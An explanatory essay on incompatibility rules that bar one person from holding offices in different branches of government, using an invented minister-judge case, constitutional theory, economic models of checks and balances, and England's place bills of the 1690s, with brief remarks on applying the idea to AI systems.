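# Incompatibility clauses: rules against holding office in two branches of government, and their equivalent for AI

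## What an incompatibility rule is

An incompatibility rule forbids one person from holding two named public offices at the same time. The offices usually belong to different branches of government. For example, a legislator may not also run a ministry, or a judge may not also sit in the legislature. Anyone who holds both offices can comply by giving one up. English politicians were writing such rules by about 1700, the American states and then the United States adapted them after independence, and many constitutions contain one today. An equivalent for AI would forbid one system, or one company's systems, from doing the work of two offices that ought to check each other.

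The rule is often confused with similar rules, and an invented example helps to separate them. Marta Lind is the minister for quarries in a small country, and she signs the permits that let companies dig. She is also a judge on the country's land court, which hears appeals from people who live near the quarries. In March she grants a permit. In October the village next to the quarry appeals, and the case comes before her.

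This country's organisation chart is sound. Parliament passed the Quarries Act, the ministry applies it, and the land court settles disputes about it. Lawyers call this separation of functions, which means that making law, carrying it out and judging disputes are distinct tasks that belong to distinct institutions. The ministry has never decided an appeal, and the court has never issued a permit. Lind is careful to keep the work of each job within the institution responsible for it.

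The country lacks separation of persons, the arrangement in which different people staff different institutions. Without it, the country loses most of the benefit of its checks and balances, which are the powers each institution has to block or review the others. The land court can cancel a permit, but Lind would be the one ruling, and she would have to find that she got it wrong in March. The constitutional lawyer Aileen Kavanagh argues in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers* that a body reviewing its own decisions is prone to bias and self-interest, and may not check them meaningfully.

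Suppose Lind leaves the bench, but Parliament also takes away the court's power to cancel permits and lets it award only compensation. Functions and persons are now both separate, but most of the check on the minister is gone. Or suppose Parliament abolishes the land court, and an official in the ministry who has never met Lind hears the appeals instead. Different people now grant and review permits, which provides some check, but a single institution does both jobs and the minister may well decide that official's next promotion.

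### Vile's pure doctrine and Montesquieu's warning

In *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory*, the political theorist M. J. C. Vile (1998) sets out what he calls the pure doctrine of the separation of powers. Government is divided into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, each of which must keep to its own function, and nobody may be "at the same time a member of more than one branch". Vile lists this last rule separately because, as he observes, one can easily imagine distinct agencies with separate functions that are nonetheless "manned by the same persons". He considers it the most dramatic part of the doctrine and notes that people often loosely treat it as the whole.

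The pure doctrine does not include checks and balances. It relies on the mere existence of several independent bodies to stop any one group from controlling the state, and Vile pointed out that it doesn't explain how to restrain a branch that encroaches on another anyway. To address this, constitution writers borrowed vetoes and impeachment from older theories of mixed government, in which king, nobles and commons restrained one another. Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, likewise treats the separation of functions and the system of checks as distinct principles, and adds a further one against putting too much power in any one person, group or agency. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*, identifies six propositions that share the name. A drafter told to "protect the separation of powers" should therefore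 ask which of these principles is meant.

Vile offered the pure doctrine as a benchmark. He conceded that few people have held it in this extreme form and that fewer have practised it. He also allowed that separate institutions do some good even when their staff overlap, because their procedures differ and people are influenced by colleagues and professional traditions. Judge Lind must hear the village's lawyer, which Minister Lind never had to do, and she may share the bench with two judges who have no stake in the permit. Kavanagh goes further. She thinks some separation of persons is advisable, but that one person can sometimes hold two offices in a way that serves good government. Defenders of Britain's old practice of letting senior judges sit in the upper house of Parliament argued along those lines.

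So separation of persons comes in degrees. For a partial separation, Vile asked how many people may serve in more than one branch, who they are, and what authority they have. An incompatibility rule is much blunter, because it either allows or forbids one person to hold a given pair of offices.

Defenders of blunt rules usually cite Montesquieu, the French judge whose 1748 book *The Spirit of the Laws* shaped constitutional thinking in Europe and America. He warned that there can be no liberty when the legislative and executive powers come together "in the same person, or in the same body of magistrates", because the people who make tyrannical laws would then also execute them tyrannically. If the power of judging joined the executive power, he wrote, "the judge might behave with all the violence of an oppressor".

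The person and the body in that phrase call for different remedies. An incompatibility rule restricts the person but not the body. Montesquieu's example of the body was the Italian republics of his time, where one class of magistrates made the laws, carried them out and judged under them. Citizens there were at risk even if no individual held two offices.

Montesquieu is also a weaker authority for incompatibility rules than his reputation suggests. In a later chapter of the same book, Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, Vile concluded that Montesquieu never worked out the problem of branches sharing staff and certainly issued no general ban. Montesquieu did not even discuss the English bills to keep royal officeholders out of the House of Commons, which had been debated for decades. But he was clearly shocked by the idea of royal ministers sitting as judges, as in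 Lind's case, because a ministry needs a few people who identify passionately with its business and a court needs people who are cool and somewhat indifferent.

### Incompatibility, ineligibility and recusal

Under an incompatibility rule, Lind must choose between being a minister and being a judge, and resigning from either post solves the problem. The rule applies even if she has done nothing improper, and nobody has to show that a particular appeal involved a particular permit.

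An ineligibility rule bars a person from appointment to an office for a set period, even if they resign from their current one. The United States Constitution contains both an ineligibility rule and an incompatibility rule in a single sentence, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Incompatibility Clause* distinguishes them by whether resigning lifts the bar. For example, if Congress creates a federal agency in the second year of a senator's six-year term, she cannot be appointed to head it until the six years are over, even if she leaves the Senate. The Heritage Foundation notes that the same bar applies to an existing office if Congress raises its pay during her term.

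European lawyers often use the word "incompatibility" differently. The *Report on Democracy, Limitation of Mandates and Incompatibility of Political Functions* quotes a definition by M. Ameller under which incompatibility never stops anyone from standing for parliament. The election is valid, and the winner must then choose between the seat and the other job within a fixed, usually short, time. In the same *Report*, ineligibility is an absolute obstacle to standing, so an official who wants to be a candidate must resign first. Resigning in time removes the obstacle for the European official, but resigning does not help the American senator. Anyone copying a foreign clause is therefore safer writing the consequence into the rule than relying on the term.

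Recusal is narrower than either. A judge who recuses herself steps aside from one case because of a conflict of interest and keeps her office. Lind could recuse herself from the village's appeal and go on hearing boundary disputes. This would disrupt little, and it would be adequate if she had signed one permit years ago. But she signs all of them, so she would have to step aside from every quarry appeal, and her colleagues on the bench would still be reviewing a fellow judge's decisions.

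People sometimes ask for recusal when their real complaint is incompatibility. While he was a United States senator, Lindsey Graham was also a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserves, and in that role he sat on an Air Force appeals court that reviewed an airman's conviction. The airman filed a motion for Graham to step aside, arguing that a senator could not be a judge on that court at all. As the Heritage Foundation recounts, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces agreed and invalidated the proceedings. Graham stayed in the reserves until 2015, apparently without sitting on another panel.

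### Three model texts

Most drafters start from an existing clause, and three old ones have served as models. The earliest is in the Act of Settlement, the English statute of 1701 that secured the crown for a Protestant line. British History Online's *An Act for the further Limitation of the Crown* reproduces the clause, which provided that nobody with "an Office or Place of Profit under the King" or a royal pension "shall be capable of serving as a Member of the House of Commons". It was to take effect only after the deaths of William III and his heir Anne, but Parliament repealed it while Anne was on the throne, and the official revised text of the *Act of Settlement* omits it.

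The American clause, in Article I, section 6 of the Constitution, dates from 1787. It prevents a person "holding any Office under the United States" from being "a Member of either House during his Continuance in Office". It covers unpaid offices as well as paid ones.

Neither clause would apply to Marta Lind, because both protect a legislature and she is not a member of one. According to the Heritage Foundation, the American clause has long been understood to let people serve in the executive and judicial branches at the same time. Early practice supports this. In 1801 President John Adams made his Secretary of State, John Marshall, Chief Justice, and asked him to keep performing the duties of Secretary of State for the time being.

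The *Virginia Constitution* of 29 June 1776 contains a rule about functions and a rule about people. The first requires the three departments to be separate and forbids each to use the powers of another. The second forbids any person to "exercise the powers of more than one of them at the same time", except that county court justices could sit in the legislature. Edward Corwin, a scholar of the American constitution whom Waldron quotes, judged that the early state constitutions recognised the separation of powers mostly in words, and that in practice the principle amounted to little more than a ban on holding several offices. If Corwin was right, the rule about people had more practical effect than the rule about functions.

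Virginia's convention also added specific rules to the general sentence. Members of the Council of State, the governor's advisers, could not sit in either house while in office, which is a plain incompatibility rule. Judges and anyone else in a "lucrative" office could not be elected to the legislature. A governor who had served three years in a row could not hold that office again for four years, which is ineligibility in the American sense. The state's present constitution, as given in Ballotpedia's *Article III, Virginia Constitution*, keeps the general sentence almost intact but lets the legislature create administrative agencies with whatever authority it chooses.

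The American clause applies to people *holding* an office, and Virginia's to people *exercising* powers. A judge who has a seat on the land court but never sits in it holds an office without exercising its powers, while a deputy with no title who signs permits in the minister's name exercises powers without holding an office. Thomas Jefferson had proposed a different wording for Virginia, under which nobody who exercises one kind of office is "capable of appointment to the others" (*Draft Constitution for Virginia*, Teaching American History). Under that version, Lind could not have become a judge without first ceasing to be minister, so his terms in the two offices would never have overlapped.

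### Five questions for a drafter

Differences like these come from choices that anyone drafting an incompatibility rule makes, knowingly or not. It helps to consider the choices in order, because a mistake in an early one leads to mistakes in later ones.

1. **What danger should the rule meet?** The English clause addressed a king who could buy votes in the Commons with salaries. Lind's country has a minister who judges her own decisions. A rule against the first danger can leave the second untouched, as the American clause does.

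2. **Which offices does it separate?** A drafter can list pairs of posts, or bar any overlap between whole branches and then add exceptions, as Virginia did for its county justices.

3. **What counts as holding one?** Lawyers still argue over whether the presidency is an "Office under the United States", and no court has settled it. The question gets harder when the holder, meaning whoever or whatever occupies the office or performs its task, is not a person. If Lind's ministry used an AI system to assess permits and the land court used the same system to assess appeals, nobody would hold two offices, and the village would have much the same complaint.

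4. **What happens to someone who breaks it?** Under the Massachusetts constitution of 1780, a legislator who accepted one of the listed posts lost the seat automatically. The airman's case ended differently, with the loss of the court's decision and no effect on Graham's place in the Senate.

5. **Who enforces it?** New members of the European Parliament must declare in writing that they hold no incompatible office, and according to the European Parliament (2019) the Parliament itself rules on disputes, apart from those that fall under national law. That makes the members judges of their own colleagues, which is a milder version of the trouble in Lind's court.

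## Deciding what the rule should protect

Whoever drafts the rule for Marta Lind's country will hear several arguments for it. An opposition member complains that ministers buy votes with jobs. The villagers object that Lind judged her own permit. A columnist thinks nobody can run a ministry and sit on a court at the same time. All of them want a ban on holding two offices, but they disagree about which offices it should cover and which exceptions it should allow. For example, the opposition member doesn't mind ministers who are judges, while the villagers don't mind ministers who sit in parliament.

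Seven purposes recur in arguments for incompatibility rules. People also often cite "the separation of powers" as a purpose in itself, so this section first considers how much that doctrine contributes.

### Separating, dividing and checking power

Sunstein finds six prohibitions in the doctrine. The legislature may not exercise executive or judicial power, the executive may not exercise legislative or judicial power, and the courts may not exercise legislative or executive power. These prohibitions restrain institutions but do not restrict who may work in them, so Lind's country complies with all six.

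Sunstein's reasons for the six prohibitions do depend on who holds each office, though. He wants to keep executive power away from the legislature so that, once Congress has made something a crime, somebody else must separately decide whether to prosecute. If the members who voted for that law also ran the prosecutor's office, the two institutions would still be distinct, but nobody would be making a separate decision. A rule about who may hold office therefore supports the six prohibitions without being one of them. Sunstein leaves aside parliamentary systems, where the question of who holds office is most pressing because ministers usually sit in the legislature.

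Waldron treats separating power, dividing it and checking it as three different principles. By separation he means that the state makes law, judges under it and administers it in distinct steps, each done in its own way, before it acts against anybody. If Lind, the minister for quarries, takes a second post, which of the three principles are affected depends on the post.

| Lind's second post | Gives her more power | Lets her review herself | Mixes two kinds of work |
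|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on the land court, hearing permit appeals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge on the family court | Yes | No | Yes |
| Auditor of the quarries ministry | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Minister for railways | Yes | No | No |

A drafter who wants to divide power should worry about the railways post, which the other two principles allow, while one who wants checks should worry about the auditor's post, even though both jobs are executive.

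An incompatibility rule serves the division of power most directly, because it limits how many offices one person can hold. It is also a precondition for checks, since people can't check themselves. It is less certain how much the rule helps separation in Waldron's sense. He worries about "executive-minded" people in a legislature, who are used to getting particular things done and may neglect the slower work of debating general rules. An incompatibility rule keeps some of them out. But Waldron also points out that a legislature can lose its focus from the inside, and a member with no second office can be just as impatient.

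### Freeing a legislator's vote from executive gifts

Historically, the most important purpose was to stop the executive from buying influence with appointments. In *One Person, One Office* (1994), Steven Calabresi and Joan Larsen argue that the American rule owed less to the theory of separated powers than to the memory of British kings "bribing" members of parliament and judges with well-paid executive posts. The practice spread to the colonies, which strictly banned it after independence.

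Separation of functions does not stop a king from paying legislators to gain influence over their votes. A placeman, a member of the Commons who also held a paid Crown post, could vote on bills and draw a customs officer's salary without either institution doing the other's work. A salaried post also gave the king more influence than a single bribe, because he could take it away after the next vote.

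A government that cannot offer legislators a second office can still buy their votes with something else. In June 2005 Roberto Jefferson, a party leader in Brazil's Congress, revealed what became known as the *mensalão*, or big monthly payment. He said that the treasurer of the governing Workers' Party was offering members of allied parties a monthly allowance, and wanted to buy the support of Jefferson's party for about 30,000 reais per deputy, then roughly 12,000 dollars. *Checks and Balances and Vote Buying in Legislatures* (Nakaguma, 2020) describes the investigations that followed. The money came largely from public companies, through fictitious advertising contracts and inflated bills, and the organisers courted the leaders of centre parties who together influenced about 175 votes, more than a third of the Congress. None of these payments required anyone to hold a second office. An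 incompatibility rule also doesn't prevent a minister from promising a member a post for after she leaves parliament, which is why some constitutions add an ineligibility rule.

The objection is sound but incomplete, because posts are an especially easy way to buy votes. They are legal and public, and the treasury pays for them. Without posts to offer, a government that wants to buy votes has to find money secretly and trust everyone it pays. In Brazil, the secret came out when an ally felt abandoned and talked. The rule makes votes riskier and more expensive to buy, which is useful, though less so than making them independent.

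Anyone who adopts this purpose should also expect effects unrelated to gifts. Calabresi and Larsen call the American clause a constitutional ethics rule, meant to weaken the president's hold on Congress. They think it mainly strengthened the presidency, by making the cabinet independent of Congress and keeping parliamentary government from developing.

### Stopping people from reviewing their own acts

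Lind's villagers are making an argument that goes back to the philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke thought that ordinary people who gather to make laws and then go home have good reason to make tolerable ones, because they will have to live under them. As Waldron explains, this works only if the lawmakers can't also decide whom to prosecute or convict. If they can, they may pass a harsh law and not enforce it against themselves.

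Separating the functions of two institutions does not stop the same people from serving in both. Suppose a parliament makes the laws and an independent service prosecutes offenders, but forty members of parliament work as prosecutors. Neither institution exceeds its task, yet the forty can choose not to prosecute themselves or their friends. Locke warned against "the same Persons" having both powers.

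People can also review their own work badly without meaning to cheat. Sunstein remarks that Congress is very unlikely to think a statute is both an excellent idea and unconstitutional. The same applies to Lind and her permit.

Defenders of double office-holding reply that conscientious people can keep two roles apart. Waldron gives the example of Northern Ireland's Diplock courts, where judges often tried criminal cases without a jury during the Troubles. A Diplock judge would issue formal directions to himself, as he would have to jurors, then make separate findings of fact, and turn to the sentence only after a guilty verdict. Waldron thinks this discipline is worth something, but also that constitutional tradition has been wise to insist on separate institutions, offices and personnel.

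The Diplock example is weaker support for Lind than it looks. The judge had to take two steps in order, and nobody asked him to reverse the first, whereas Lind would have to announce that she had broken the law. If self-review is the danger, the rule can still be quite narrow, because it only has to separate an office from those that review it. Lind could sit on the family court, for example.

### Requiring a second person's consent

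Requiring a second person's approval is useful even when nobody is reviewing an old decision. Sunstein defends the division between lawmaking and enforcement partly because it gives citizens "two layers" of protection. The state can't punish someone until the legislature has banned the conduct and a prosecutor has decided to act. If the same person does both jobs, the second approval adds no protection.

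But it isn't obvious why a second person would ever refuse to sign. The best-known formal answer comes from the economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which can't foresee every situation and so leaves officials room for abuse. Elections are the main remedy, but an imperfect one. Separating the executive from the legislature helps if their interests conflict and policy needs the agreement of both. In their approach, roughly, one body decides how much tax to raise and the other how to spend it.

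Suppose first that one official both raises and spends public money. In this example, with invented numbers, she can skim up to 60 million crowns by overtaxing, and keeping her job is worth 20 million to her in total. Voters can only look at the accounts afterwards and decide whether to dismiss her. If they dismiss her for skimming anything at all, she will take the 60 million and go. To prevent that, they have to let her skim 40 million and stay, because 40 million plus a job worth 20 million equals the 60 million she could take. Elections therefore reduce the voters' loss from 60 million to 40 million.

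If the post and its rewards are instead split between a treasurer, who decides only how much to raise, and a commissioner, who decides only where the money goes, each job is worth 10 million and neither official can skim alone. If the treasurer raises the extra 60 million, the commissioner has no reason to share it, so he keeps it all. The treasurer gets none of it, and the voters dismiss her for overtaxing them. Because she can predict this, she raises only what public services cost, which leaves nothing for the commissioner to skim.

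The simple numbers make the benefit look larger than it is because they reduce the loss to zero. In general, two officials with opposed interests keep less for themselves than one official would.

The benefit disappears if the two collude. If the treasurer is confident that the commissioner will hand over half, raising the extra money brings her 30 million, three times what her job is worth. To keep the pair honest enough to stay in office, voters must again let them skim 40 million, the same amount as with a single official. Separate people have to find a way to trust each other before they can collude, while one person holding both offices does not. This is the clearest argument in the model for a rule about persons.

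Officials can reach the same result without making a deal. The economist Boranbay finds that when two agenda-setters decide the allocation first, they collude tacitly, because each has a claim on any money not spent on public goods. In the example, if a standing rule gave the treasurer and the commissioner half of any surplus each, the treasurer would gain from every extra crown she raised. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the decisions as well as the number of people making them.

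Splitting an office protects voters only if each official needs the other's approval. Without that requirement, it can even make things worse. In an earlier version of the work, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), Persson, Roland and Tabellini warned of a "common pool" problem, in which several officials draw on the same money and none of them bears the full cost. Suppose the treasurer and the commissioner can each take money from the treasury without the other's approval. Voters would have to let each of them skim 25 million. If the commissioner takes 25 million, the treasurer could take the remaining 35 million and lose a job worth 10 million, so letting her keep the job and take 25 million is just enough to deter her. The two officials take 50 million in total, which is worse for voters than having one official.

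#### When a second official costs citizens more

Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin take the criticism further in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers* (1994). They model voters, a legislature and an executive, and show that dividing functions between the legislature and the executive can work systematically against voters. They conclude that liberals, who would be expected to favour the separation of functions, should generally presume against it.

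A familiar example from economics, two tolls on one road, shows how dividing power can hurt the public. Suppose that the number of carts using the road each hour is 12 minus the total toll, and that the road costs nothing to run. If one person owns the whole road, she charges 6, so six carts come and she earns 36 an hour. A toll of 5 or 7 would earn her only 35.

Now suppose the road has two owners, one at the bridge and one at the hill, each with a gate that every cart must pass. Each chooses the toll that maximises their own income, given what the other charges. If the bridge toll is *b* and the hill toll is *h*, the bridge owner earns *b* × (12 − *b* − *h*), which is highest when *b* is half of 12 − *h*. The hill owner faces the same calculation, so both end up charging 4. If either moves to 3 or 5 while the other stays at 4, that owner's income falls from 16 to 15.

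Drivers now pay 8 instead of 6, and only four carts come. The owners earn 32 between them, less than the single owner's 36, so everyone is worse off. This happens because the bridge owner ignores the tolls lost at the hill when a higher bridge toll drives carts away.

If the two owners colluded, they would cut their tolls to 3 each and drivers would be better off, because each owner can charge drivers independently and drivers pay both tolls. In the treasury example, collusion hurt the public. The treasurer and the commissioner could take money only by acting together, so distrust between them protected the taxpayer.

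Real offices can resemble either case. Suppose a quarry company needs a permit from a minister and a certificate from an inspector, and each expects a bribe. A rule against one person holding both jobs would probably raise the total the company pays. If the inspector can only cancel unlawful permits, and can't ask for anything in return, the same rule protects the village from unlawful quarrying.

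It also matters whether citizens want the thing that having two officials makes scarcer. A toll that turns carts away is bad for drivers, but Sunstein's two layers are meant to let a second decision stop a prosecution. He acknowledges that if an executive doesn't care about clean air or workplace safety, its power to say "not now" can harm the people the law was supposed to help, and the two layers may be worse than the problem they address.

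#### Consent for sale

Nakaguma models a legislature in which the person whose consent is necessary can sell it. Two groups of voters each have one legislator. One legislator, chosen at random, proposes how to divide a fixed sum between the two groups and the legislators themselves. If the other legislator doesn't agree, the existing division stays. The proposer can win agreement by offering the other group of voters a better share, which is how checks and balances are supposed to work, or by paying the other legislator directly. When the proposer bribes the other legislator, the legislators keep more for themselves than they would if no second consent were necessary, and the voters on the proposer's side support the bribe because it brings them a larger share.

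Buying consent becomes more likely when society is polarised, when the existing division is very unequal and when legislators care little about keeping their seats. An incompatibility rule that bans legislators from ministerial posts could therefore make some votes easier to buy, if it makes a seat less attractive to ambitious people.

Citizens may also come to see the second consent as an obstacle. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) model voters who choose how strong the checks on an executive should be. Voters who believe the checks are blocking necessary reforms may weaken them, even knowing that the executive will enrich itself. Forteza and Pereyra apply the model to Latin American presidents who won popular support for loosening controls, some with pro-market programmes and some with anti-market ones.

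The second consent has another benefit, which these objections do not undermine. Two officials with opposed interests have a reason to expose each other, and Persson, Roland and Tabellini found that under suitable checks this helps voters get information. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* compares a president who decides alone, one who needs the assent of Congress, and one who may either ask for it or act alone. Voters who fear that the president is biased protect themselves with lopsided electoral rewards and punishments. They rely less on this crude method when there are checks inside the government.

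The second person must also be able to notice something the first one missed. Two officials with the same training, or two AI systems that make the same mistakes, may both sign a bad permit in good faith.

### Tying ambition to one office

In *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay supporting ratification of the American Constitution, James Madison explained why one branch of government would resist another. He didn't expect officials to be virtuous, so he wanted their personal interests tied to "the constitutional rights of the place". "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. A judge whose own importance depends on her court, for example, will defend the court's powers.

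The argument depends on officials whose ambitions are tied to a single institution. If Lind is both minister and judge, she loses little when the ministry ignores a ruling, because she gains roughly as much power as minister as she loses as judge. The law can give the two institutions entirely different tasks and still leave nobody with a motive to defend the weaker one. An incompatibility rule makes her choose one office, so her importance comes from that institution alone.

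Critics answer that officials' ambitions follow their party. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that rivalry between Congress and the president depends heavily on whether the same party controls both. Congress investigates and obstructs a president of the other party, but the rivalry can almost vanish when one party controls both, because a member's re-election then depends more on the president's success than on the powers of Congress. Waldron accepts that this limits Locke's argument, since cooperation between party colleagues can undermine the separation even if different people hold the powers.

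In the treasury example, a party lets the treasurer trust the commissioner because it can punish whoever breaks a deal and reward both of them later. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical comparison of political systems. They found that legislative cohesion, which is typical of parliamentary systems, brings more waste and higher taxes than separation of powers, though it also spreads benefits more equally.

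Defenders of Madison reply that officials still tend to judge what to do by the interests of their institution, though this institutional loyalty is weaker than he hoped. Under President George W. Bush, Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy James Comey resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme they believed went beyond the law. In 2011, government lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments opposed President Barack Obama's intervention in Libya on legal grounds, while lawyers at the State Department and the White House defended it. Chief Justice John Roberts, a Republican appointee, reportedly changed his vote to uphold Obama's health care law, perhaps out of concern for the court's standing.

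The best example from Congress dates from 1946, when it reorganised itself to supervise the executive more effectively, cutting House committees from 48 to 19 and Senate committees from 33 to 15. Defenders have to go back that far for an example this good, which suggests that institutional loyalty is weakest in the legislature. These cases also don't show how often officials behave this way, because the defenders picked cases that party loyalty explains badly. They do show that two people from the same side can disagree. Ashcroft belonged to the president's party and still refused, which would hardly have been possible if one person had held both offices.

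An incompatibility rule removes a competing loyalty but doesn't create a new one. Whether Lind's successor defends the land court will also depend on who appointed him, how long his term is and where he hopes to work next. A drafter worried mainly about parties needs another rule too, such as one that gives the opposition the chair of the committee that audits spending, as Britain's House of Commons does with its Public Accounts Committee.

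### Dispersing power as a good in itself

Some people object to one person holding two powerful offices even if the offices never interact. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason in *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their life arbitrarily, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Officials dominate citizens when nothing forces them to consider the citizens' interests and opinions, and Pettit lists dispersing power among the conditions a constitution should meet to prevent this.

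Lind's good character is therefore irrelevant. The villagers depend on her goodwill for both the permit and the appeal, and would even if she ruled for them. Separation of functions doesn't help, because it limits what each office may do but not how many offices one person can hold.

Waldron lists four reasons someone might want power dispersed. It limits the damage that one fallible or corrupt official can do. Competition between centres of power may be healthy. Citizens who get no satisfaction from one office can try another. Dispersal may also have symbolic value, because it shows that nobody in the state is sovereign. A rule about persons serves the first and third of these reasons fairly well. For example, if Lind runs the quarries, the railways and the family court, a villager she dislikes has no other official to try.

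Kavanagh raises a difficulty for anyone who relies on dispersal alone. If concentration of power were the only problem, a state could solve it by scattering powers at random. Hardly anyone would accept that, because people care which body makes which decision. They want courts to be independent and legislatures to answer to voters. Dispersal gives Lind a reason to give up an office, but it doesn't determine which one.

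Counting offices is also a crude way to measure power. The minister of finance may dominate more people from one office than Lind does from three. An incompatibility rule wouldn't affect the minister, but it would force a village librarian to resign from the parish council. Pettit's own standard is whether someone can hold power to account. A single well-supervised office could meet that standard, and two offices held by different people could fail it if neither person is accountable.

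Locke also worried about dispersing power. He thought that enforcing the law at home and conducting war and diplomacy abroad were different powers, but he wanted the same people to exercise both. Both powers need the force of the community, he reasoned, and putting that force under different commands would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin". His argument is a reason not to treat every combination of offices as an evil. Someone who values dispersal for its own sake has to judge, without a formula, how much coordination to sacrifice for it.

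### Full attention to one job

Lind's critics at the newspaper have a more ordinary complaint about delay. She hears appeals on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the quarry inspectors wait until Wednesday for a decision. Separating the functions doesn't prevent this, because each institution is doing its own work, only slowly. Calabresi and Larsen count inefficient administration among the disadvantages of letting members of Congress hold executive posts.

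Waldron's account of the three functions suggests a better version of the argument. The jobs require different kinds of attention as well as time. A legislator should think about general rules without a particular person in mind. An administrator has to plan and decide, and a judge has to listen to two parties and apply rules that someone else made. Someone who switches between these jobs every week may carry the habits of each into the others, even with plenty of time.

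Attention is a poor reason for an incompatibility rule, though, because the concern applies equally to a minister who runs a farm or writes novels, and neither of those is a public office. If time is the problem, a limit on outside work deals with it more directly. The concern is also weaker for public work that doesn't fill a year. Locke thought that making laws takes a short time while enforcing them never stops, so his legislators could spend most of their time at home.

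Holding two jobs can also make someone better at each. According to Kavanagh, British defenders of having judges in the House of Lords argued that the judges brought legal knowledge to lawmaking. A small country may have only a handful of people who understand mining law, and barring them from holding two posts could leave one post with nobody competent to fill it. So a drafter concerned mainly with divided attention should consider exceptions for part-time posts, advisory bodies and small places. A drafter trying to stop officials from reviewing their own decisions should refuse most of those exceptions, because a part-time judge can uphold a permit she issued as easily as a full-time judge can.

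### Public confidence

Lind may have been fair when she dismissed the villagers' appeal, but they cannot know that. They can see only that the person who granted the permit also upheld it, and they may reasonably stop bringing cases. Separation of functions does not help here, because the villagers still see the same person doing both jobs. On this argument, the rule protects a court's reputation even if no judge has misbehaved. The same worry is usually raised about judges who sit on political commissions, where they may lend the court's reputation to a government that needs it.

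Public confidence is the loosest of the seven purposes, since almost any bad appearance can justify a ban, and public feeling is an unreliable guide to whether an institution deserves trust.

A drafter can't judge from a government's popularity whether its officials check each other properly, as Brazil's *mensalão* scandal shows. The share of Brazilians who rated President Lula's government good or excellent fell from more than 42 per cent in 2004 to 31 per cent by October 2005, at the height of the scandal. Nakaguma compares opinion surveys from before, during and after the crisis. Approval fell by 15 percentage points among better-off voters and by 8 among the poorest, then recovered by 9 and 17 points respectively. The recovery coincided with economic growth and the expansion of cash benefits for poor families. Lula, who always denied knowing about the payments and whom investigators never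 directly implicated, won re-election in October 2006 with 60.8 per cent of the vote. Many voters apparently weighed the scandal against other things they cared about, which was reasonable.

The presidents whom Forteza and Pereyra discuss had the public's confidence while they dismantled the controls on their own power, so a rule meant only to maintain confidence would have given no reason to stop them. Confidence works better as a reason for extending a rule that already has another purpose. Suppose the rule exists to stop people from reviewing their own acts, and Lind has granted only one permit in ten years. The risk to justice is tiny, and recusal would remove it. The drafter might still bar her from the land court, because villagers who see the minister's name on the door cannot easily find out how many permits she signed.

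## Choosing how far to separate ministers from parliament: England since the 1690s

English politicians spent much of the 1690s arguing about whether the King was using jobs to buy the support of members of the Commons. Over the next three centuries Parliament tried a total ban on office-holders sitting in the Commons, a ban on holders of certain offices, a rule that let voters decide whether a newly appointed member could keep his seat, a list of forbidden posts, and a limit on the number of ministers who could sit there.

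### The placemen and the King's veto

William III and Mary II took the throne in 1689, and William went to war with France, so he had to keep asking the Commons for money. Most contemporaries counted around 100 placemen in a House of 513 members, though some of the government's critics claimed far more. From 1690 the court had an explicit policy of directing the placemen to advance the Crown's business, especially votes on taxation, and some of them received part of the money they voted for.

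Placemen held only a fifth of the seats, but low attendance made their votes count for more. If 250 members attended, including all 100 placemen, and the placemen voted together, the court would need only 26 of the other 150 members for a majority. In a full House it would need 157 of the other 413. The count of placemen also leaves out members who hoped for a post. Calabresi and Larsen note that the King could win their support merely by holding out the prospect of one.

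Macaulay's *The History of England from the Accession* describes two remedies that reformers proposed, a law excluding placemen from the Commons, known as a place bill, and a three-year limit on each parliament. The Tories, the party of the landed gentry and the established Church, generally preferred a place bill. Their rivals, the Whigs, favoured a well-funded war and toleration for Protestants outside that Church.

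The first serious place bill passed the Commons in the winter of 1692 and failed in the Lords. A second followed a year later. Under it, a member elected after 1 January 1694 who accepted a paid post from the Crown would lose his seat and could not return to that Parliament. The date exempted sitting members, so those who already held Crown posts could keep them until the next election. The Lords added an exception for a member whose voters chose him again after his appointment. This would have readmitted secretaries of state, whom the Commons needed to question, along with officials it had no need to question, such as naval storekeepers. The Commons accepted the change, but William vetoed the bill in January 1694.

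The Commons debated the veto on 26 January, and notes of the speeches survive in Anchitell Grey's collection, *Debates in 1694*. Sir Thomas Clarges feared that voters would hate members for giving away the people's money "in effect, one to another". Mr Hutchinson said the bill was meant to show the world "that we give our Votes, and do not sell them". Sir Francis Winnington thought well of many office-holders, but believed they would never have received their offices if they had not been members. Others defended the King. Mr Brewer said he voted to make William king and would never vote to "unking him".

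The House resolved, with only two or three members dissenting, that whoever had advised the veto was an enemy to the kingdom. A committee drafted a closing paragraph for the House's protest, asking William to find another way to achieve the bill's purpose, but the Commons voted it down, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The weaker replacement asked him only to listen to Parliament instead of secret advisers. William answered that he had the highest esteem for the constitution, but made no promise about the bill.

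The King gave out the posts, and he also had to approve any law barring members of parliament from holding them. Parliament had more success with narrow bans placed inside tax acts, which the King could hardly refuse because he needed the money. It excluded excise officials from the Commons in this way in 1700 and customs officials in 1701.

### The total ban of 1701

The clause in the Act of Settlement went much further, covering every paid Crown office and royal pension. By 1701 Parliament expected the crown to pass eventually to the German house of Hanover and wanted limits on a foreign king in place before he arrived. The same act protected judges from dismissal at the King's pleasure.

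Because the ban did not take effect immediately, no current placeman had to give up anything. The delay made the ban easy to pass, but it also gave Parliament years to change its mind before anyone had tried the rule.

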